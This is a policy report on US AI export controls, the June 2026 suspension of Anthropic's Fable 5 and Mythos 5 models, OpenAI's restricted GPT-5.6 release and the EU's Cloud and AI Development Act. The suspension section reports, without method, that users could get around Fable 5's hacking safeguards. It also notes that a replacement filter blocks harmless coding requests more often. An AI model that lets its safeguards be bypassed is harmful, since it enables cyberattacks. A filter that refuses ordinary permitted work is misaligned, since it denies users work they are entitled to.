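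Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one of the groups. Its package combines its cloud system and AI agents with models from Salesforce and other companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it hardly needed the programme to start selling abroad. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned of this problem in June in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, arguing that the administration should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Whether the first 33 packages meet that standard will depend on what they sell and where.

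A second phase opened for applications on 30 November. It lets companies form a group for a single deal and supply only the layers the buyer needs. That may suit European customers better, since few want to buy a whole stack from one country.

By early December, the packages had been on offer for less than three weeks, and the largest known deals had come from direct agreements between governments. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States as part of deals for American chips. Qatar followed on 23 November. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. Qatar must control physical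 and remote access to the chips and check who the customers are.

### A shared base against Chinese suppliers

American officials present this as an offer to allies as well as a sales campaign. In the International Trade Administration's announcement of the call for proposals, William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, said the programme would help ensure that the world's next AI infrastructure rests on American "technology, standards, and values". He has Chinese infrastructure in mind as the alternative. The call for proposals favours markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, and American support could change the decision. Scott says the main targets are countries of the "Global Majority", broadly Africa, Asia and Latin America.

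The argument is stronger for models than for chips. Huawei's chips are so scarce that a European buyer who turns down Nvidia is more likely to go without than to buy Chinese. But anyone can download China's open-weight models. If the allies each spend modest sums on national models that cannot match China's, many companies will use the Chinese ones. A shared American base would avoid some of that duplication, and the supplier would be a country whose courts and elections allied governments understand.

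The allies also supply parts of the base, such as the Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals that chipmakers need. A separate State Department initiative, Pax Silica, covers this side of the trade. In June the department announced an expansion of the group (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026), and in August it announced a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials among allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). In this trade the US and its allies depend on each other, which makes the idea of a shared base more convincing than it is for models or cloud services.

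### Chip licences for the rest of the world

The US government has long required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Since January 2025 it has repeatedly considered requiring licences for exports to almost every other country.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement and sorted countries into three tiers. According to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, allies could receive unlimited chips, much of the world a limited number, and countries of concern none. The administration wanted to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and among its close allies. Trump's Commerce Department considered the rule burdensome. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce,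 Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

In late February 2026 the department sent other agencies a draft replacement that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Freifeld reports the conditions from a document that Reuters saw. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need its government to give assurances to Washington. For 200,000 or more, the buyer's country might have to invest in American data centres or provide security guarantees.

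Biden's rule had sorted buyers by country, but under this draft the requirements depended mainly on the size of the purchase, so close allies would have lost their automatic access. Even a modest order from a company such as Mistral might have required assurances from the French government, unless the final rule exempted small purchases.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. An official said it had always been preliminary, and a former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided over how to reconcile AI supremacy with national security. In July, The Economist's *Sovereign AI, independent of America and China, is a pipe dream* reported that the department was still considering rules to vet every sale of American-designed AI chips worldwide. Buyers might have to accept inspections or monitoring, or invest in American AI infrastructure.

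As of early December 2026, the department has not adopted such a rule. It did adopt the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That regulation took effect on 19 November and formally removed Biden's worldwide requirement, which nobody had enforced in 22 months. It mostly concerns Chinese companies that use American chips remotely, but it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

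None of the five is in Europe, but the commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Brazilian cloud company therefore needs a licence to build a data centre with Nvidia chips in São Paulo, while Amazon can build one there without a licence. The exemption makes sense if the worry is smuggling, since Washington can punish an American company more easily, but it also steers Brazilian customers towards American cloud providers.

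The conditions in the withdrawn draft have reappeared in individual deals. Qatar is getting more than 200,000 chips and has accepted security requirements. In 2025, it promised to join an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion that includes investment in the United States. The Commerce Department mentions that promise alongside the chips but doesn't describe it as a condition for receiving them. Bargaining case by case gives Washington much of the leverage of a worldwide rule, at least over countries that already need licences.

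### Asking allies to buy while keeping the power to refuse

The Commerce Department released the November regulation on a Sunday, named the 33 export groups the next day, and announced the Qatar deal a week later. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the United States to promoting its technology worldwide while preventing uses that threaten its security. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a Chinese analysis from March, had already described American policy as a combination of promotion and control. It expected the controls to include a tiered review of chip sales, which Washington had just withdrawn, but its general description has proved accurate.

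American officials can fairly reply that the two aims need not conflict. Almost every country restricts exports of sensitive technology, and a French buyer loses nothing when Washington stops a Chinese company from renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The aims do conflict when the controls reach allies, as they would have for chips under the February draft and did for models under the June order against Anthropic. According to The Economist, Macron responded that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could "turn off the switch" at will.

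The export programme does not address his concern. Under the call for proposals, an endorsement gives American sellers benefits such as faster licence reviews and help from diplomats, but gives the buyer no assurance that supply will continue. The document also warns that an endorsement does not guarantee an export licence, so a foreign ministry could choose a package that an American ambassador had recommended and then find that the Commerce Department would not license the chips.

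## How a US order shut off two models worldwide

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law for the first time to stop people from using an AI model, though it had controlled exports of AI chips for years. Its letter was about two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Within hours nobody, including Americans, could use either model. The controls lasted 18 days.

### From release to shutdown

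Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. At the start of June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

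The US government knew Fable 5 was about to be released. American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to Anthropic said the government had also approved the release, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

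*A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials could not easily dismiss the warning as a rival's complaint. The government feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities to cause harm.

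Accounts of the next day conflict. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly turned to export controls when he refused. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. But a person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. The accounts agree that Amodei argued in several calls that the weakness was narrow. Those discussions lasted hours, while officials had helped test the model for weeks.

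The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, when it was 11:21 p.m. in Paris.

### The letter and the deemed-export rule

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter covered every country and every foreign national, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

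Formally, the order was a licence requirement, not a ban, but that made little difference that night because Anthropic had no licence and no time to get one. Six days later, two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress were still asking, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what criteria the department would use to grant one.

The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home countries. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled designs to a French engineer on a work visa, for example, the law treats the designs as exported to France. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents but has no exemption for a company's own staff, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the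 researchers it needed to fix the problem.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, and Mayer Brown considers its use against all foreigners unprecedented.

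Lawyers also questioned whether using a hosted model is an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never receives the model's parameters or code. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

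The government had two possible replies. The first was that access to a model can eventually give away the technology, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, since the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The second was that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped somebody build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable. It would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking the whole model, which a German company might be using for harmless work such as writing invoices.

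An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the main legal question open.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic also cut off US citizens, which the order did not require, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

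Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied the order. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that people can disguise their location with cheap software. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, but customers sign up with an email address and are not asked for a passport. Many people use the model without signing up, through a program that their employer or another company has built. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for such hidden connections in coding tools, sales software and automated systems.

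A company could check its customers' nationality, much as banks already check identity, if it had enough time and was willing to lose customers who objected. But Anthropic had to choose that Friday evening between shutting everyone out and risking criminal penalties.

### The evidence and the process

The government had a reasonable case for acting first and settling the technical questions later. If a safeguard has failed, hostile intelligence services may learn to exploit it while officials and engineers argue about how serious the failure is. Unlike a cyberattack, a mistaken suspension can be reversed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a version of this argument and calls the government's case persuasive.

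Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other models already offered the same abilities. It later tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reports that they could find the same flaws. If so, the weakness would have given Chinese intelligence nothing it couldn't already get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the reported problem. Officials might reasonably have worried that a related method would unlock more abilities, since Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

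The government has not published the evidence that would settle this. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both sets extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if strong safeguards had one serious gap, but neither Kessler nor Anthropic has offered that explanation.

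Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for the release of models that fail high safety standards to be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company objected that officials had not followed a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It also warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse.

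The complaint about transparency is hard to rebut. The letter was private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it, though he said the law did not require them to. The complaint about technical facts may also be right, but outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the government's evaluation.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security.

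### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. The company was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to settle. The government was also under pressure, because more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking it to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex to a second letter. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The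 letter did not mention Fable 5, so it remained unavailable.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

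In its own announcement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them and a significant amount of computing power. It also promised to send officials its misuse reports before publishing them. The company had already trained a new filter that blocks the reported problem in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the settlement inconveniences paying customers.

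### Evidence about cut-off risk

The order showed that the US government can shut off an AI service in one evening by writing to a single company. Legal doubts did not delay the shutdown, because Anthropic complied while objecting. Customers who rented the model through another company's cloud also lost access, and Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services after the controls ended.

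The episode is much weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, but most could presumably go back to the model they had used the previous week. Programs set to switch automatically to the newest model were more exposed. An order covering every American developer would have been much harder to work around.

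There is also no sign that Washington meant the order as pressure on its allies. It treated France and Russia alike, and American customers lost access too. Europeans who fear that a president might withdraw AI services during a trade dispute now know that he could do so quickly, but they still don't know whether he would.

Allies fared worse than Americans when access returned. The clearance of 26 June went to US institutions, while foreign governments and companies had to wait. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners in Project Glasswing. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, without specifying whether this included the foreign partners. American officials had also worried that some Mythos users were too close to China, and reportedly had a South Korean telecoms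 company in mind.

The shutdown was probably short partly because it hurt Americans. Domestic customers and members of Congress complained, and a long ban would have damaged an important American company. A future order might not meet the same resistance. The list of 26 June let the government decide access organisation by organisation, which is much easier to enforce than a rule about nationality. If developers also start verifying their users' identities, officials could exclude foreigners for months without inconveniencing American voters.

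### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-5.6, to only about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The government requested this restriction but did not order it. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release while the administration worked out how to test new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's announcement of the most powerful version, also describes a limited preview "at their request". No export-control letter to OpenAI has become public.

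Descriptions of the government's role vary. OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. But Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which the company proposed names and officials gave feedback.

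OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so the order alone does not explain why it agreed. But two weeks after that order, the request would have been hard to refuse. Kessler himself linked the order to companies' cooperation in July, when he told Congress that they now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the voluntary procedure. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

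The request makes it less likely that the June order was meant only to punish Anthropic. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, which suggests they were worried about any model this good at hacking. But they treated OpenAI more gently, perhaps because relations were better or simply because OpenAI had not yet released its model.

For a European customer, a delayed release does less damage than a withdrawal because nobody has built anything on the model yet, but it is harder to contest. Anthropic's customers had a letter to challenge in court, while a company missing from OpenAI's list had no published criteria and no obvious way to appeal. OpenAI said the arrangement should not become the default because it kept the best tools from users, including "global partners". It planned a general release within weeks, and by October it had moved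 on to a successor, GPT-6 Astra.

### Limits on access since July

As of early December 2026, no second export order against an AI model has become public. One could still exist, because "is informed" letters are confidential and a company could comply without explaining why a product was late. The department's November regulation on remote access covers chips and servers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and does not extend the June restrictions on models.

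Anthropic itself imposed the newest limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) dates the essay to 30 November. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the training delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

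Unlike the June order, the release pause was Anthropic's choice, applies to Americans as well as foreigners, and does not take away a model that anyone is already using. But European customers have no more say over it than they had over Lutnick's letter. A pause on general release still allows limited releases to chosen partners, as with Mythos 5 in June, so a European bank that is not a partner could wait longer for the next model than an American competitor that is.

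## What the EU's Tech Sovereignty package would do

Nine days before the US order shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the European Commission proposed a package of measures to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign technology. It has four parts, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). The Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which is unrelated to the American CLOUD Act, are proposed laws. The Open Source Strategy and a roadmap for using AI in the energy sector are non-binding policy plans.

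Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the shutdown brought the package more attention than any policy paper could have. But the package would have done less about the shutdown than the timing suggests, because Washington cut off two models and most of CADA's binding rules cover the cloud services that models run on.

### Chips

The Chips Act 2.0 would support the design and manufacture of advanced chips and limit permit procedures to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). It would also make it easier for the EU to invest directly in cross-border chip projects, as Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* reports. W.Media's *EU proposes tech sovereignty package* (2026) lists two smaller measures: closer cooperation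 with partner countries and a "quality label" for chip-making regions.

Faster permits help companies that already want to build factories, but they don't provide customers, and a new European AI chip would have to compete with Nvidia's, for which developers have already written most of their software. CADA is meant to create some demand for European chips. Data centres that use them would find it easier to win special status and public support, and suppliers that use them could earn extra points in public tenders. CADA would also support research on AI servers built around processors designed and made in the EU. These are reasonable first steps, but a leading chip factory takes years to build and equip, so Europe would still be buying most of its AI chips from American companies in 2030.

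### Data centres and AI computing capacity

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026) is supposed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity. Its explanatory text allows five to seven years for this, but the attached financial statement sets a deadline of 2030. By 2035, capacity should meet the EU's needs.

The main tool is the "acceleration zone". Every member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one zone within six months of the law entering into force. The government would carry out the planning and environmental assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue one baseline permit. A developer would need further permits only for anything the baseline permit did not cover. The authorities would have 12 months to decide on a complete application, and a single office would help developers with the paperwork.

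The baseline permit would not cover connection to the electricity grid, which Kapoor considers the real bottleneck. Governments would have to study each zone's energy needs at least every three years, and grid operators would have to account for the results in their plans. That should help with lines that nobody has planned yet. In the meantime, a company could get its building permit within a year and then wait much longer for power.

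The rules for these zones do not require a European owner. Amazon could build in one on the same terms as OVHcloud, and governments would have to allocate land and other resources without discrimination. The Commission could also name individual data centres "strategic projects", which would make them eligible for public support. A project would need to meet two of five criteria, such as supporting hospitals or research, helping to stabilise the grid, or using European chips. An American company could therefore qualify without buying European chips. This part of CADA would put more computing power in Europe and under European law, but Americans could own much of it. The Commission plans to track the share of capacity that European companies own but has set no target for it.

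The goal of tripling is also less ambitious than it sounds. It covers data centres of every kind, including those that store email and host websites. The Europe 2031 forecast projects that AI data centres alone will grow roughly tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2031, without assuming that CADA passes.

The EU's own large computing projects are the AI gigafactories. The Commission's April 2025 plan called for up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, 26 times as many as in the cluster on which Mistral trained Large 4. In June 2026 the Commission described their deployment as "ongoing", but CADA sets no opening dates. CADA would require each government to include investment in computing infrastructure, such as gigafactories, in a national cloud and AI strategy.

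CADA would do more for developers of frontier models. If at least three member states pooled computing time for a project, the Commission could recognise it as a "frontier AI priority project", and the EU would then at least match the time they contributed. This could double a European team's computing time, but only if the EU had unused time in its share of its public supercomputers. Climate scientists and drug researchers also use those machines, and CADA does not pay for new ones.

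### What makes a supplier sovereign

American companies already sell "sovereign" clouds in Europe, but customers have no common standard for comparing them. CADA would create one, with four "Union assurance levels". The table summarises the levels, using Großwald's short descriptions of the requirements. The last column is partly a judgement, because the detailed criteria are in an annex that the Commission could amend.

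| Level | Main requirement | Who checks | Could an American-owned cloud qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure located in the EU | The provider itself | Probably |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | An independent auditor | Uncertain |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | An independent auditor | Not unless the Commission approves the United States |
| 4 | Full transparency and control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | An independent auditor | No |

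Chizhik (2026), in *CADA*, similarly concludes that level 3 is practically impossible for providers under American control. CADA takes its definition of control from the regulation on the EU's defence fund, which defines it as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. Under that test, Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud would fail at level 3 because Amazon owns it. S3NS, which uses Google's technology, has a better chance because Thales is the majority owner, but it might still fail at level 4, where the origin of the software also matters.

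The Commission wants the most critical and sensitive data to be stored in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. Storage in Europe alone is the weakest protection on this scale. The higher levels address the reach of American law, which Carniaux confirmed in the French Senate.

A provider seeking one of the top three levels would pay for its own audit and then apply to the authority in its home country. That authority would have 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states would have another 60 days to object. The Commission would settle disputes. Once recognised, the service would count as sovereign throughout the EU. EU-wide recognition is probably the most useful part of the scheme for European companies, which now must meet different national standards when they sell abroad.

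Foreign companies could still reach level 3 if the Commission approved their home country. The country would have to meet six conditions:

- The EU has formally found its data protection adequate.
- It has no power over providers that would conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data.
- It cannot force a provider to degrade or interrupt a service, or to apply sanctions and embargoes that are not legitimate under EU or national law.
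- It does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its own market is open to European cloud companies.
- It gives those companies equivalent access to public contracts.

The United States would struggle to meet several of these conditions. The CLOUD Act is a problem under the second, and the order of 12 June is almost exactly what the third and fourth are meant to exclude. The Commission discussed its plans with Britain, Japan and Switzerland before publishing them, and these countries look like stronger candidates. But they also have sanctions laws and export controls, so whether they qualified would depend largely on how strictly the Commission applied the conditions to friendly countries.

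### What public buyers would have to do

Each member state would have a year from the law's entry into force to identify which public activities help to preserve "public order". The candidates include defence, policing, justice and border control, along with essential sectors such as health and energy. The government would then assign each activity it identified to level 2, 3 or 4, considering how sensitive the data are, what would happen if a foreign state obtained them, and how much harm an interruption would do. It would have to repeat the exercise every two years.

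After that, a public body responsible for one of these activities could buy only cloud services recognised at levels 2 to 4. Every other public body would need at least level 1. If an existing service did not meet the required level, the body would have at most 12 months to switch to one that did. The Commission expects most public services will not need the highest levels.

A buyer could ignore the levels if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. CADA does not define "disproportionate", so a reluctant ministry could argue that its costs qualify. Publicly owned utilities are outside the procurement rules, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

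A separate rule would require buyers to give some credit for "Union added value", such as European software, hardware or research, in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, which could decide a close contest but not one where the European bid is much weaker. Suppose an American company scored 95 of the 105 points for price and quality and none for added value, while a European rival scored 85 and full marks for added value. The European bid would win by 100 to 95. If it had scored only 75 for price and quality, it would lose by 95 to 90.

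The Commission could also buy cloud and AI services on behalf of national authorities, once at least two member states had signed up. This would help small agencies that cannot negotiate with a large supplier. Public bodies with spare computing capacity could share it through a "EuroCloud Federation" and charge only what the sharing costs them.

Private companies would not have to follow the purchasing rules. Operators in essential sectors, such as banks and private hospitals, could choose to assess their suppliers in the same way. But Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) points out that the Commission could later make such assessments compulsory in particular sectors. The Commission could also prescribe measures to reduce the risks, which might affect more buyers than the rules for ministries.

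Some governments have already changed suppliers without CADA. France is doing so for its civil servants' video calls and did so for the gendarmerie's office software. The law would matter more in countries where nobody has made changing suppliers a priority, because every ministry would have to consider what it would do if its supplier stopped providing service.

### A ministry buys an AI assistant

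Under the present rules, a justice ministry that wanted an AI assistant to summarise case files could buy access to a closed American model through an American cloud with servers in Frankfurt. EU data-protection law would apply, and the ministry could add its own conditions, but no general EU rule would require it to check who controlled the supplier or whether a foreign government could stop the service. If the US government issued another order like the one in June, the assistant could stop working the same evening.

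Under CADA, the government would first have to assess the risk. Justice is on the list of sensitive areas, so suppose the government assigned case files to level 3. The ministry would check a public register of recognised services and invite bids only from companies offering one. The assistant would be covered because CADA's definition of a cloud service includes remote access to an AI system. An American cloud would not qualify, but a European cloud company running Mistral Large 4 on its own machines could bid and would probably also earn some points for Union added value.

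However, the definition covers only the delivery of the AI system, not the system itself or the model underneath. A European company could therefore reach level 3 while serving an American model, if the developer allowed it to host a copy. It could also serve a Chinese open-weight model, unless other rules on security or supply chains prevented it. Excluding the model makes some sense when it is a downloaded open-weight model, because no foreign government can take the copy away. It makes less sense for a licensed American model, because the US government could stop the developer from updating or supporting it.

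The gap would matter most if the European company only forwarded the ministry's questions to servers in the United States, because a new American order would stop the assistant as quickly as before. An auditor should catch this, since the audit covers dependence on outsiders to deliver the service, but a supplier could cite the exclusion to dispute the finding.

If no recognised service were good enough, the ministry could use an exemption to buy the American one, though it would have documented the risk and checked the alternatives first. A culture ministry that wanted help with press releases would probably need only level 1, for which an American company with data centres in Europe could certify itself.

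None of this would happen soon. If the law entered into force at the beginning of 2028, the first risk assessments would be due a year later. A ministry that then had to change suppliers could take until 2030 to do so.

### Open-source software

CADA contains an article headed "open source first", a principle that Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes as a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software. But the article would only require governments to "encourage" public bodies to use open-source components, taking into account security, total cost and other objective criteria, so a ministry that preferred Microsoft Office could probably justify keeping it.

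The practical measures are modest. The Commission would run a catalogue of software for reuse, and public bodies that chose to release their software would have to list it there. National and local open-source offices could join a network to exchange templates and advice. If a Danish agency had released a program for processing permits, a Portuguese one could find and adapt it instead of paying for a new one. But the catalogue wouldn't fund the program's maintenance, and maintenance is a cautious IT department's main worry.

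The separate Open Source Strategy comes with €2 billion over seven years, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). That averages less than €300 million a year for the whole EU. It could make a real difference to small projects maintained by volunteers, but it would not fund a European equivalent of Microsoft's full product range.

The energy roadmap also includes developing "sovereign and secure AI models for the energy sector", according to the European Commission's *Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty* (2026). A specialised model that forecasts electricity demand needs far less computing power than a frontier model, so building such models is a more realistic project for Europe than catching up with Anthropic.

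### The money

Open Future lists headline sums of an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. It warns that these are mostly "mobilisation targets", sums the Commission hopes to attract, largely from private investors and national governments, rather than money in the EU budget.

The Commission estimates that CADA itself would need far less, at €34.6 million from the EU budget between 2028 and 2034. About €25.2 million would go to staff and €9.3 million to operations. Public authorities would pay another €54.3 million in fees to use the joint purchasing service and share computing capacity. Carrying out the law would take 25 staff, 15 of whom already work for the Commission.

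The Commission plans to take the operating costs, which make up most of the €34.6 million, from programmes in the next long-term budget. Only the ten additional posts would need extra funding. Larger sums for research and infrastructure could come from the same budget, especially from the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. Governments and Parliament still have to negotiate that budget, so the amount available for AI is not yet known.

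Public authorities already buy a great deal of cloud computing. By redirecting part of that spending, CADA could help European suppliers more than a grant would, because a company can borrow against a long contract. This is the best financial argument for the package, but it holds only if ministries switch suppliers. The Commission has committed to raising the European share of the cloud market above its present 15 per cent by 2035, but has not said by how much.

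### Cost and quality for buyers

European clouds offer fewer services than Amazon or Microsoft, and few are large enough to host all of a ministry's systems. If many public bodies had to move to level 3 at once, the small number of qualified suppliers could raise their prices. Staff might also get worse tools. If a ministry switched from Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4, its staff would notice the difference in some kinds of work, though perhaps not in summarising letters.

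The Commission replies that lower long-term costs and faster purchasing will compensate public authorities. Long-term savings are plausible where a supplier has locked customers in and raised its prices, but the proposal gives no figure for them. The exemptions are a better answer, since buyers could refuse an extreme price. But if exemptions are easy to get, the most dependent ministries would remain dependent.

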